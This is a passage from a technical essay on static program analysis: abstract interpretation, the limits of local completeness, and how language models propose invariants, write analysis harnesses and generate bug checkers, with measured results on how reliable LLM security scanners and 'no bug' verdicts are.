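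The best transfer function for $f$ maps $a$ to $\alpha(f(\gamma(a)))$, because every sound transfer function gives an answer at least as large. This formula doesn't provide a way to compute the answer, because $\gamma(a)$ may be enormous or infinite. Even the best transfer functions can lose precision when an analyser applies them in sequence. Monniaux gives the example `y = x; z = x - y;` with `x` between 0 and 1. The best transfer function for the first statement puts `y` in $[0,1]$ too. Intervals can't record that `x` and `y` are equal, so the best transfer function for subtraction then puts `z` in $[-1,1]$, although `z` is always 0.

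For this reason, the analysis can give different results for two programs that do the same thing. Suppose that the test in the add-3 loop were `i != 102` instead of `i < 100`. The program would still count to 102 and stop. Removing one number from the middle of an interval doesn't change its bounds, so the new test doesn't narrow the interval inside the loop, and the interval at the loop head stays at $[0,\infty)$. But the loop can end only when `i` equals 102, so the exit interval is $[102,102]$ and the assertion passes without congruences. However, an analyser that also checks for arithmetic overflow now warns that `i + 3` might exceed the largest integer, which it would not do for the original version. Carpenter and Giacobazzi trace this dependence on how the code is written to the rounding between steps. Rounding loses no precision in the result if the next step is locally complete for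 the output of the previous one.

### Listing the programs that lose nothing

Carpenter and Giacobazzi study whether one can tell in advance which programs an abstract domain suits, in an idealised setting where the analyser treats the whole program as a single operation and uses the best possible rule for it. They fix a domain and a set of inputs and ask which programs are locally complete for those inputs. If the domain can describe the input set exactly, every program is locally complete. If the domain is non-trivial and can't describe the input set exactly, no algorithm can list the locally complete programs, even one that runs forever.

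The proof uses a small program that returns 100 if its input is 7 and otherwise runs forever. Suppose the real inputs are 0 and 10, which the interval domain represents as $[0,10]$. The program never returns on the real inputs, but the interval includes 7, so the best rule gives 100 as a possible result, and the program is therefore not locally complete.

We can change the program, as in the proof of Rice's theorem, so that on input 7 it first simulates another program `a` and returns 100 only if `a` halts. The new program is locally complete exactly when `a` runs forever, because then it returns nothing and there is no precision to lose. If an algorithm could list all the locally complete programs, we could therefore solve the halting problem by running `a` while searching the list for the new program. A similar argument shows that no algorithm can list the programs that are *not* locally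 complete either, if the input set is nonempty.

The locally complete programs do have a *covering*, though, which is a list that contains only locally complete programs and includes at least one for every behaviour that such programs can have. For domains such as intervals, Carpenter and Giacobazzi build one by modifying every program in turn. On inputs outside $[0,10]$, the modified program behaves like the original. On an input inside that range, it computes the original's output, then runs the original on the real inputs, 0 and 10. It returns the first output once the smallest interval around the outputs for 0 and 10 contains it. If that never happens, it runs forever.

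The modified program is always locally complete, and it behaves exactly like the original if the original was already locally complete. Otherwise, it behaves differently. In the first example above, the modification removes the output 100 and leaves a program that never returns anything. So engineers can learn something from the covering about which behaviours are possible, but they can't use it to remove false alarms from the code they have.

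### Analysers that surprise their users

Monniaux approaches incompleteness from practice and separates two causes. In the add-3 loop, no interval at the loop head would be good enough to prove the assertion, so the domain is too weak. In other programs, the domain contains a suitable invariant and the search fails to find it. This loop, adapted from one of Monniaux's, moves an index around a circular buffer with positions 0 to 42:

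```c
int i = 0;
while (1) {
    if (trigger()) {
        i = i + 1;
        if (i > 42) i = 0;
    }
}
```

The interval $[0,42]$ is an invariant, but the standard search doesn't find it. The analyser starts with $[0,0]$ and widens to $[0,\infty)$ when the upper bound grows to 1. Narrowing doesn't help, because `i` keeps its old value whenever `trigger()` returns false, so another pass gives $[0,\infty)$ again. If `i` instead started at an unknown value between 0 and 42, the first interval would be $[0,42]$, one pass would leave it unchanged, and the analysis would succeed, even though it had less information about the initial value.

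Monniaux describes other cases. In one, adding a variable that only counts something makes a polyhedral analysis lose an upper bound on a different variable. In another, the analyser can derive that `l` is greater than 1 because `l` equals `j + 1` and `j` is positive. If it is also given that `j` equals `i + 1`, it rewrites `l` as `i + 2` and loses the bound, because it has no information about `i`. This kind of behaviour caused some false alarms on industrial programs. The analyser remains sound, but a small edit can trigger a warning about code that hasn't changed.

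Some methods avoid the problem by calculating the best invariant directly. In the add-3 loop, $[0,h]$ is a fixed point only if $h = \min(h,99) + 3$. If $h$ were 99 or less, the equation would become $h = h + 3$, which is impossible, so $h$ must be 102. A solver can do this case analysis automatically. An exact method has only one right answer, so two implementations of it should always agree, which makes them easier to test. Monniaux and colleagues found a subtle bug in their analysis of processor caches by comparing it with a slower exact tool.

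Exact methods don't exist for every domain, and some of them are slow. A good guess is useful where no method is sure to find an invariant. For example, in 2023 Monniaux knew of no algorithm to decide, for any non-trivial class of programs, whether a suitable polyhedral invariant with any number of faces exists. Monniaux had also proved that there is no such algorithm for programs with quadratic tests.

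### What a language model may guess

*Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) describes two ways of using language models that preserve soundness. In the more common one, the model proposes something, such as an invariant, and a separate tool accepts or rejects it. In the other, the model guides the analysis, but only through choices that cannot affect soundness.

Checking a proposed invariant takes one application of $F$. Suppose a model outputs $[0,50]$ as the invariant at the head of the add-3 loop. One pass gives $[0,53]$, which does not fit inside $[0,50]$, so the analyser rejects it. If the model outputs $[0,200]$, one pass gives $[0,102]$, which does fit, so $[0,200]$ is a valid but loose invariant, and the same pass tightens it to $[0,102]$. If the proposed invariant is that `i` is a multiple of 3 between 0 and 102, the check succeeds and the assertion follows.

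The check can also reject true statements. For example, `i` is never 101 at the loop head, but the check rejects this statement on its own because 98 satisfies it and 98 + 3 is 101. The model would have to add that `i` is a multiple of 3. Rejecting a true statement can leave a false alarm in place, but it can't cause a missed bug.

A model can also suggest widening thresholds, which are values for the analyser to try before it jumps to infinity. For the circular buffer, a person or a model reading the code would probably suggest 42. The analyser then widens $[0,1]$ to $[0,42]$, finds that another pass changes nothing and stops. With a threshold of 10, another pass would give $[0,11]$, so the analyser would move on to the next threshold or to infinity. A threshold of 50 would give $[0,50]$, which is sound but less useful.

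Letting a model choose the domain is safe for the same reason, provided that it picks from a library whose transfer functions are sound. Such choices matter a great deal for objects in memory, because a program may create any number of them and an analyser has to put them into a limited number of groups, with one description for each. A coarse grouping mixes unrelated objects and causes false alarms, but a sound analyser still covers every value that any object in the group may hold. *ABSINT-AI* lets a model choose how to describe each object in a JavaScript program, using clues such as naming conventions. The model works through a restricted interface and never changes the analyser's record of the program's state. In *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis* (Wei, Zhang and Urban, 2025), a model similarly chooses the abstract addresses under which the analyser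 stores values, and the analyser stays sound whatever the model answers.

A transfer function is different, because nothing later in the analysis corrects a mistake in it. Suppose a model writes a rule for the test `i < 8` that returns $[0,7]$ for every input range, as if `i` were always a valid array position. The analyser then reports that the original `put` is safe, and every later step builds on the same mistake. Trying the rule on a few ranges of positive numbers would not reveal the problem. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses a solver to check each proposed rule, because soundness must hold for all of the infinitely many descriptions in a domain.

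Borrowing the structure of abstract interpretation doesn't make an analysis sound either. Mitchell and Wang propose a framework in which a model's judgements about a program spread from one component to another until nothing changes, much as intervals do. But these judgements record how strong the evidence is for and against a claim, such as "weak support, strong refutation". Mitchell and Wang make clear that the final, stable judgements needn't cover everything the program can do. They intend the framework for questions that depend on documentation or security notices, where no formal check exists.

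### Assumptions about the surroundings

A sound analyser can also miss a bug because someone has described the program's surroundings wrongly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, found an example in an Android audio driver. The driver reads a 64-bit integer supplied by the user and rejects it if it is greater than 16. It then stores the number in a 32-bit integer and uses that as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. The value $-(2^{32}-17)$ passes the test because it is negative, but it becomes 17 when cut down to 32 bits, so the loop writes past the end of the array. An earlier filter based on a language model and a human review had both missed the bug.

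Analysing the whole Linux kernel precisely is impractical, so Li and colleagues have a model write a *harness*, a small C program that sets up the data a driver needs and then calls the driver. Frama-C with its Eva plug-in, one of the two analysers that passed NIST's evaluation, then analyses the resulting program. A model might reasonably write a harness in which the user's number lies between 0 and 16. Eva would then correctly report that the harness cannot write outside the array, but the real driver would still have the bug. Eva cannot detect the mistake because its input does not include the rest of the kernel.

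EVIDENT restricts what the model may write. Every number that the harness supplies must range over all the values of its C type, so the model chooses where an input enters but not how large it can be. EVIDENT then compares each relevant input's range when the harness creates it with its range when the driver starts, in case the harness includes a test that changes it. It also confirms that Eva reaches the suspicious operation. In one harness, the model had given a data structure the wrong layout, so Eva found an invalid access early on and analysed nothing after it. The lack of a warning at the suspicious line was therefore not evidence that the line was safe. Finally, EVIDENT checks for gaps in the data path given in the original warning, because another harness had left out a function and reached the same line by a different path.

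These checks don't prove that the harness preserves every bug. For example, they don't cover constraints that link several inputs or deliberate evasion by the model. Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. With four models, it removed between 78 and 102 of the false alarms and none of the confirmed bugs. When they relaxed the restrictions on the harness, EVIDENT began to miss real bugs.

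## What a language model's "no bug" verdict is worth

A report that a program has a bug is a claim about one run, and anyone who finds an input that makes the program fail has confirmed it. A report that a program has no bug is a claim about every run. Write $\mathrm{Err}(r)$ for "run $r$ triggers the error". The two claims are then

$$\exists r.\ \mathrm{Err}(r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall r.\ \neg\,\mathrm{Err}(r)$$

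Neither a single test nor a plausible explanation can confirm the second claim. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked a Gemini-based assistant about a function much like `put`, which returns `x[index]` if `index < len` and 0 otherwise. They told it that `len` was the size of `x` and asked whether the access was safe. In one answer, the assistant said that the comparison prevents any out-of-bounds access. In another, it pointed out that `index` could be negative. The models are old and a current one would probably get this right, but the wrong explanation sounds as plausible as the right one.

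Sistla and colleagues translated the model's reasoning into logical facts so that a conventional tool could check whether the conclusion followed from them. On questions about whether two pieces of code are equivalent, this caught six of the model's eight wrong answers. They left checking whether the facts are true of the code for later work. Without that check, the tool can accept a wrong conclusion because it follows from a false premise, such as "`index` is never negative" when it can be.

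### Bugs that nobody wrote a rule for

Scanning with a language model has an advantage over fixed checks. A rule finds only the kind of bug its author had in mind, and even a sound analyser covers only the kinds of error it was specified to check. Neither will detect that a website shows one customer's invoices to another unless somebody has specified who may see what. A model can sometimes infer those permissions from the rest of the code.

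Vlcek makes this argument in *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code* on behalf of AISLE, which sells an AI-based scanner. The article is marketing, but it reports that AISLE's system found 20 of the 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed across three consecutive security releases. OpenSSL had already been through years of human review, fuzzing and static analysis.

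It also doesn't matter how a model found a suspected bug if a test then confirms it. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt et al., 2026) describes a system whose model-based agents reported 2,933 findings in 14 programs. The system then tried to trigger the suspected bugs by running the code in isolation. For 644 findings it obtained runtime evidence, such as a crash or a report from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses while a program runs. Some of the other 2,289 may still be real, because a failed attempt to trigger a bug is weak evidence that the bug isn't there. Sometimes the system couldn't get the program running, so it records "could not be tested" separately from "not exploitable".

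### What scanners miss

Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, measured how many of 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications different tools missed. (SAST, or "static application security testing", is the security industry's name for conventional analysers.) A tool got credit only if it located both the place where an attacker's data enters and the dangerous operation it reaches, usually to within two lines. Claude Code's security review command, running the model Opus 5, found 85. Snyk Code, a conventional analyser, found 89. Together they found 101, and five more AI configurations found none of the remaining seven. All the researchers work for Snyk, but they also report that the AI tools found at least seven real vulnerabilities that were missing from the benchmark's list and that Snyk Code had not reported.

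Some of the misses had little to do with the model's ability. Claude Code's built-in review instructions exclude one class of vulnerability, regular expressions that an attacker can make extremely slow, and allow reports of two other classes only at very high confidence. Opus 5 found nine of the benchmark's 20 vulnerabilities in these three classes with those instructions, and 16 with a general audit prompt. Another scanner, DeepSec, selects files by a fixed procedure before any model runs. For 52 of the 108 vulnerabilities, it selected none of the files involved. An empty report from such a tool might mean that the model examined the code and found nothing, that the instructions excluded the bug, or that the model never received the file.

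Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 configurations twice each on one production codebase whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. The "harness" is the set of prompts and tools around a model. The runs found 265 distinct security flaws that survived review. The best configuration found 160 of them, or 60.4%, in its two runs, and 38 came from only one model. These figures overstate how much the scanners catch, because the 265 exclude any flaw that every run missed. The full collection, which also includes ordinary bugs, contains 65 confirmed defects that all 48 runs missed.

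False alarms vary just as widely. In the same experiment, 5.5% to 34.5% of security reports were false or could not be confirmed, depending on the configuration. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives false-positive rates of 15% to 46% for leading models on single functions, where the rate is the share of harmless functions that a model flags. I would put less weight on these figures because they use a different measure and the paper promotes a competing model of its own.

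Two runs of the same scanner often disagree. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that 35% to 83% of the flaws found by at least one run were found by both, depending on the configuration. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results across three identical runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which used Snyk Code's findings as its reference, runs disagreed mostly on reports that did not match a Snyk Code finding. When a model matched one of these findings, it usually did so in all five runs (134 of 158 cases), but only 22 of the 161 other reports appeared in all five.

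Consistency would not settle the matter anyway. A model that overlooks the same bug in five runs out of five is perfectly consistent.

### What statistics can add

If nobody can prove that a scanner misses nothing, perhaps someone can measure how much a "safe" verdict should reassure us. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{bug}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{no bug}\mid\text{safe})}=\frac{P(\text{bug})}{P(\text{no bug})}\times\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{bug})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{no bug})}$$

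where "safe" is the model's verdict. The last fraction is small only if the model rarely clears buggy code and usually clears correct code. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested models on C and C++ functions in pairs, one version with a vulnerability and one with the fix. A small DeepSeek model with reasoning turned on flagged 78% of the vulnerable versions but cleared only 36% of the fixed ones. The last fraction is therefore about 0.22/0.36, or 0.6. For a function with an even chance of being vulnerable, a "safe" verdict from this model lowers the probability from 50% to roughly 38%. These pairs are a hard test, since the two versions may differ by a single line, and a stronger model should do better.

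To bound the miss rate itself, someone can plant known bugs and count how many the scanner catches. Let $q$ be the probability that it misses a bug. If it catches all of 100 independently chosen bugs, the 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which such a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^{100}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.0295$$

If a scanner catches all of 100 bugs, its miss rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. One miss in the hundred would raise that bound to 4.7%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the scanner would have to catch about 3,000 bugs without a miss.

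A scanner with a 3% miss rate can also leave several bugs in a large program. If the program has 200 bugs, we should expect the scanner to miss six. The chance that it finds all 200 is about 0.2%, assuming that the misses are independent.

The larger problem is that the bound applies only to bugs from the same population as the planted ones. Snyk Code found 82% of the vulnerabilities in Snyk's benchmark, but Vlcek reports that it found only 12.1% of those in *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026). Snyk's researchers took some of their vulnerabilities from deliberately insecure demonstration programs and planted the rest with an AI coding assistant. HoF-Bench consists of 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI systems discovered in eight established projects, on which people had already been able to run conventional tools. The scoring rules also differ, and each company's benchmark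 favours the kind of tool it sells, but either result would still have been a poor predictor of the other.

The programming language also makes a large difference. Simecek and colleagues ran ten small or inexpensive models on HoF-Bench and told them which files to examine. After four passes, the median model had found 81% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities but only 31% of those in C. A perfect score on planted JavaScript bugs would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model finds bugs in a C library. Attackers make the test bugs even less representative, since anyone who can run the same scanner can concentrate on the bugs it misses.

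### Running the scanner again

If a scanner misses 30% of bugs and its runs are independent, four runs together miss only $0.3^4$, or 0.8%. Real runs aren't independent. The best model on HoF-Bench, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities in four passes. Going from one pass to four added at most about 20 for any model, so a single pass by GPT-5.6 luna must have found at least about 45. At that rate, four passes would have found about 88 if they were independent and every vulnerability had the same chance of detection.

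The passes fall short because some bugs are hard for a given model every time. Suppose that a share $h$ of bugs is invisible to it and that it misses each of the others with probability $m$. After $k$ runs, the miss rate is

$$h+(1-h)\,m^k$$

which never falls below $h$. With $h = 0.2$ and $m = 0.125$, one run misses 30% of bugs, and four runs still miss 20%.

Simecek and colleagues fitted a more gradual version of this idea. In their model, the probability $p_{ij}$ that scanner $i$ detects vulnerability $j$ depends on the scanner's strength $\theta_i$ and the vulnerability's difficulty $\delta_j$:

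$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\alpha+\theta_i-\delta_j$$

Repeated passes by the same scanner on the same vulnerability gave more similar results than independent draws would, even after accounting for the scanner's strength and the vulnerability's difficulty. Adding a parameter for this correlation made the statistical model's predictions much more accurate.

Using different models helps a little more than repeating one. One pass from each of the four leading models together found 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four passes of the best model. Given a short security briefing about the code, all ten models with four passes each found 84 of the 95 vulnerabilities. Nine of the 11 they missed were in C code.

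### Models that dismiss warnings

Companies also ask models for "no bug" verdicts on individual warnings from conventional analysers. An analyser may raise hundreds of warnings, most of them false alarms, so a model that dismisses the false ones saves a lot of work. Each dismissal is a claim that no run of the program can trigger the reported error.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can filter out false alarms at Tencent, where developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning. Its dataset has 433 warnings about null pointers, array bounds and division by zero, of which 105 were real bugs. The most accurate method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions along the path to the suspected error, then has a model judge whether a run could satisfy them all. With each of four models, it removed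 94% to 98% of the false alarms for at most 12 cents per warning.

LLM4PFA also dismissed between 12% and 25% of the real bugs, or around 13 to 26 of the 105. Tencent expects a tool to retain at least 90% of them. Still, a dismissal was some evidence that a warning was false, since 24% of all the warnings were real but only 4% to 7% of those LLM4PFA dismissed were. When the researchers simply showed a model the warning and asked whether it was real, 15% to 20% of the dismissed warnings were real, so a dismissal was very weak evidence. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, which are no longer current. The cases that every method got wrong tended to involve long functions with many conditions.

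Models reject their own correct findings too. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each configuration review its reports in a separate session. A later review judged 680 of the 1,232 rejected reports correct. Many duplicated a report that the same run had kept, but the models still discarded about one in ten of the confirmed flaws they had found.

Giving the model an analyser's results doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the model has to decide when to believe them. Liu and Gao attached notes to the functions in their experiment and varied whether the notes were true. For a vulnerable function, they might falsely note that an earlier line checks that an index is at least 0, when that line only returns an error code. For a fixed function, they might falsely note that the new check is missing. In both cases, the model could refute the note by reading the function.

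Across 11 model configurations, false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and for two configurations they significantly improved it. The model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances were more harmful, reducing detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to verify each claim, it refuted about three quarters of both kinds, so the main problem seems to be that it doesn't verify assurances unless prompted.

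Not every model showed this pattern. One model in the first group disputed assurances more often than alarms, and one of the seven models in a follow-up experiment showed no asymmetry. The remedies also worked inconsistently. A change of wording raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions but had no significant effect on a second set. Checking each note in a separate call, and then showing the model which claims the code contradicted, gained 12 points on new functions for one model. Another model gained 6 points, which might have been chance.

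This matters for anyone who gives a model the output of an unsound analyser. The model may check the analyser's warnings but accept its incorrect "no bug" results, which hide bugs.

### Taking the decision away from the model

Li and colleagues designed EVIDENT so that the model writes only the harness around the driver, and a separate analyser, Frama-C's Eva plug-in, determines whether the reported error can happen there.

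The negative number from the Android audio driver shows why this division of labour helps. The driver does roughly the following, where `v[0]` is a 64-bit integer under the user's control and `items` has 16 elements:

```c
if (v[0] > 16) return -EINVAL;
int n = v[0];
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = v[i];
```

The value $-(2^{32}-17)$ passes the test because it is negative. The assignment then keeps only its lowest 32 bits, which amounts to adding $2^{32}$, so `n` becomes 17. The loop runs with `i` from 1 to 16, but the last valid position is 15, so the final write is outside the array.

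The user can also choose how far the loop goes. For instance, $-(2^{32}-1000)$ turns into 1,000.

After the test against 16, `v[0]` lies between $-2^{63}$ and 16, and cutting such a number down to 32 bits can produce any `int`. A reader who sees the test just before a loop over 16 elements will easily miss this and conclude that the warning is false. Eva tracks the range, so it can't rule out the write unless the harness wrongly restricts `v[0]` to between 0 and 16. In that case, the model's mistaken assumption is in the harness instead of its explanation, and a program can at least look for it there.

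EVIDENT starts from a warning that lists where the untrusted data enters, the places it passes through, the chain of function calls and the operation that might fail. The model chooses which function in that chain to start from, and an earlier start brings in more of the kernel's own code and requires more set-up. A later start skips any checks in the functions before it, so Eva considers inputs that the real kernel would reject, which can preserve a false alarm but can't hide a bug.

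The model must build the driver's data structures and connect them, but it may not choose numeric values. Instead it writes `x = abstract_value(x)`, which gives `x` the full range of its type. It also may not fill a structure with zeros, a common shortcut in C, because that would fix the value of any field the model had missed. EVIDENT then checks the input ranges, the suspicious operation and the reported path for remaining mistakes. In one harness, for example, the model had set an index correctly but then added a test that returned early if the index was too large.

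If a check fails, the model gets the result and tries again, up to a limit. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the harness passes every check and Eva rules out the error. It keeps the warning if Eva runs out of time or is too imprecise to decide, or if the model never produces an acceptable harness.

### What the restrictions cost and save

Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with two systems in which the model's verdict is final. BugLens gives a model structured steps for assessing a warning, and Codex is a general coding agent that could search the whole kernel source. Li and colleagues also tested several weakened versions of EVIDENT to see which parts mattered. All results below are for GPT-5.5 on the same 200 warnings.

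| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Confirmed bugs lost (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, with instructions to avoid misses | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT, model chooses input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, full input ranges, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| EVIDENT, model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

With all four models, EVIDENT removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms without discarding any warnings about real bugs. Weaker models mostly made it less useful, because they more often failed to write an acceptable harness, which left the warning in place.

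EVIDENT is less accurate than its rivals. With GPT-5.5, it classifies 71.0% of the warnings correctly, compared with 76.5% for BugLens. But accuracy weights a dismissed bug and a leftover false alarm equally, which is wrong for a kernel driver. Someone can check a false alarm in a few minutes, whereas a dismissed bug may stay in the driver for years.

Most of the protection comes from the rule on input values. When the model could choose those values, EVIDENT lost nine bugs, eight of them because the model had picked too narrow a range. In the variant where GPT-5.5 made the final decision after seeing Eva's results, it removed four fewer false alarms than Eva alone and lost four bugs. It lost three of those bugs because it reasoned incorrectly about C's integer rules, and the fourth because it overrode a correct warning from Eva.

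Using GPT-5.5, EVIDENT left 58 false alarms in place. Eva's limited precision contributed to 22 of these, and incomplete descriptions of the functions the driver calls contributed to 21. An attempt costs about 50 cents in model fees and takes around ten minutes, nearly all of it spent running Eva.

### Why the checks are not a proof

Write $P$ for the real program, $H$ for the harness together with the driver code, and $e$ for the reported error. Eva can establish that $e$ is unreachable in $H$. To conclude that $e$ is unreachable in $P$, we also need

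$$e \text{ reachable in } P \;\Rightarrow\; e \text{ reachable in } H$$

EVIDENT checks for particular ways this implication could fail, chosen because models had made those mistakes. It doesn't prove the implication in general, which would require the precise analysis of the whole kernel that EVIDENT is designed to avoid.

A harness could pass the checks and still hide a bug. Suppose the model adds a test that returns early unless two inputs `a` and `b` are equal. Each input can still take every value of its type, so the range check passes. But if Eva's more precise final analysis keeps track of the equality, it will exclude every run in which `a` and `b` differ. Or suppose a driver fails only when two pointers refer to the same object. The harness has to create specific objects, and if the model creates a separate one for each pointer, it excludes the bug without restricting any number.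 The path check also has a gap, because it confirms that Eva reaches each place on the path but not that any single run visits them all in order.

The result also depends on unverified parts, such as the simplified versions of kernel functions and the code that matches Eva's warnings to the original ones. It holds for only one build of the kernel. In one of the 200 cases, Eva ruled out an error because a configuration option had disabled the branch that led to it. That was correct, but a manufacturer that enables the option would need a new analysis.

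The experiment can't close these gaps either. By the same calculation as for the planted bugs, losing none of 40 bugs gives a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the loss rate, and that bound holds only if the 40 are a random sample of the bugs EVIDENT will be used on. Of the 40, 39 came from the same detector, in two groups of drivers. Li and colleagues had also developed the checks on these same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a different model.

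EVIDENT's guarantee therefore holds only if the harness preserves the bug. Anyone who doubts a dismissal can read the harness, rerun Eva and point to any line that excludes a real input. If Codex dismisses the same warning, a reviewer has only its explanation and must redo the analysis to check it.

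## Checkers that language models write from past fixes

EVIDENT needs a model for every warning it examines. A model can instead write a checker once, and a conventional analyser can then run it on any amount of code without the model. Somebody still has to tell the model what to look for, and old bug fixes are a cheap source of instructions. A patch comes with two versions of the same code, and a checker for the bug should warn about the old version and stay silent on the fixed one. If $C(p)$ is the number of warnings that checker $C$ raises on program $p$, the requirement is

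$$C(p_{\text{old}}) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad C(p_{\text{new}}) = 0$$

This requirement specifies a checker by one example, which many different rules can fit. Suppose a patch repairs `put` by adding `i >= 0` to its test. A checker that warns about any function named `put` without the text `i >= 0` meets the requirement but is useless on the rest of the program. A checker that warns when an index has an upper limit but no lower one also meets it, and would find the same mistake elsewhere, but would miss a write with no test at all. The range-tracking analyser meets the requirement too, so running a checker on the two versions of `put` can't show which of these rules the model wrote.

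Wu and colleagues, who turned 2,710 fixes into 1,033 rules for their model-based agents, warn that a fix may also add its check some distance from the dangerous operation. A rule copied from the changed lines then detects the absence of that particular fix instead of the flaw. If the programmer had repaired the callers of `put`, for instance, the array would not appear in the patch.

### From a Linux patch to a checker

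The Linux function `devm_kzalloc` reserves memory for a device driver and returns a null pointer if it fails. A driver that uses the result without checking it can crash the kernel. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *KNighter*, found at least six patches for this mistake, dating back to 2017 or earlier, but no tool that looked for it systematically. A typical patch, shortened here, adds two lines:

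```diff
 p = devm_kzalloc(dev, size, GFP_KERNEL);
+if (!p)
+    return -ENOMEM;
 p->host = host;
```

KNighter turns such a patch into a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, an open-source engine that follows possible paths through C code. The engine calls a checker at chosen events, such as a function call or a memory access.

1. **Pattern.** A model reads the commit message, the changed lines and the full text of the changed functions, and describes the mistake. KNighter favours narrow patterns. "Unchecked result of `devm_kzalloc`" is much easier to implement than "unchecked pointer that might be null", which requires a list of every function that can return null.
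2. **Plan.** The model sets out the steps in words: record each pointer that `devm_kzalloc` returns, mark it as checked when a branch tests it, and warn if the program uses an unmarked one.
3. **Code.** The model writes the checker from a template, with nine helper functions and three worked examples. People spent about 40 hours preparing the examples.
4. **Compilation repair.** If the code doesn't compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
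5. **Validation.** KNighter runs the checker on the files that the patch changed, before and after the patch. If the checker fails, the process starts again from the pattern, for up to ten attempts in the main experiment.
6. **Refinement.** The checker scans the whole kernel, and a model judges a sample of five warnings. If too many are false alarms, the model edits the checker, for up to three rounds.

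The `devm_kzalloc` checker raised a false alarm on `if (unlikely(!pmx))` because it didn't recognise the line as a null check. Linux programmers use `unlikely` as a hint to the compiler that a condition is rare, and it doesn't affect the result of the test. The model refined the checker to recognise that form. KNighter accepts such an edit only if the false alarms disappear and the checker still distinguishes the original pair.

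The validation test is looser than the requirement above. A checker counts as "valid" if the patch reduces its warnings and fewer than 50 remain, so one with 50 warnings before the patch and 49 after it would pass.

### What KNighter found

Yang and colleagues tried KNighter on 61 Linux patches for ten kinds of bug, using OpenAI's o3-mini model. KNighter produced valid checkers for 39 of them, at an average cost of 24 cents per patch. After refinement, 37 checkers met its standard for practical use: either fewer than 20 warnings on the whole kernel or at most one apparent false alarm among the warnings sampled. Sixteen of the 37 reported nothing. A model filtered the warnings from the others and kept 90, of which 61 were real bugs.

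This gives a false alarm rate of 32% for the checkers and the filtering model together. The rate is likely to be higher for the checkers alone. When Yang and colleagues sampled 79 unfiltered warnings from the valid checkers, only seven were real.

With further checkers from another 100 patches for null-pointer bugs, KNighter found 92 previously unknown bugs in Linux. Developers confirmed 77 of them and fixed 57. Sixteen have CVE numbers, which identify publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Smatch, a hand-written analyser that kernel developers use, detected none of the real bugs that KNighter found. For example, it had no information that `devm_kzalloc` can return null. Yang and colleagues did not test how many of Smatch's real findings the generated checkers would miss.

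Writing the code was the hardest stage. Of the 22 patches that yielded no valid checker, 13 failed because of the implementation, seven because of the plan and two because of the pattern. Newer models still struggle with it. *TyPatch* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026) compared its own system with KNighter, which produced only 27 valid checkers in 167 attempts using GPT-5.5. One common fault is hard to spot by reading the checker's code. The compiler had replaced calls to functions such as `memset` with equivalent code, so a checker that looked for those calls was never triggered.

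Yang and colleagues counted 207 attempted checkers that compiled and ran but could not tell the two versions apart. Of these, 173 raised no relevant warning on either version, and the other 34 warned about both.

### Queries over a database of code

CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, stores facts about a program in a database, and its checkers are queries on that database. A typical security query looks for a path from a *source*, where untrusted data enters, to a *sink*, where it can do damage. A *sanitiser* along the path makes the data safe. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write such queries from a vulnerability's public description and its patch.

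In one example, a Java program passes the body of a web request to an XML parser. An attacker can include declarations that make the parser fetch private files or contact internal servers. The patch turns off support for these declarations. A query for this bug therefore needs the request body as its source, the parser call as its sink and the new setting as a sanitiser. It also needs extra steps that connect the parser to the place where the program configures it, which may be in another file.

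Let $\Pi_Q(P)$ be the paths that query $Q$ reports in program $P$, and let $\Delta$ be the code that the patch changed. A query succeeds if

$$\exists \pi \in \Pi_Q(P_{\text{old}}):\ \pi \cap \Delta \neq \emptyset \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall \pi \in \Pi_Q(P_{\text{new}}):\ \pi \cap \Delta = \emptyset$$

At least one reported path must go through the changed code in the old version, and none may do so in the fixed version. Warnings about other parts of the program don't count either way.

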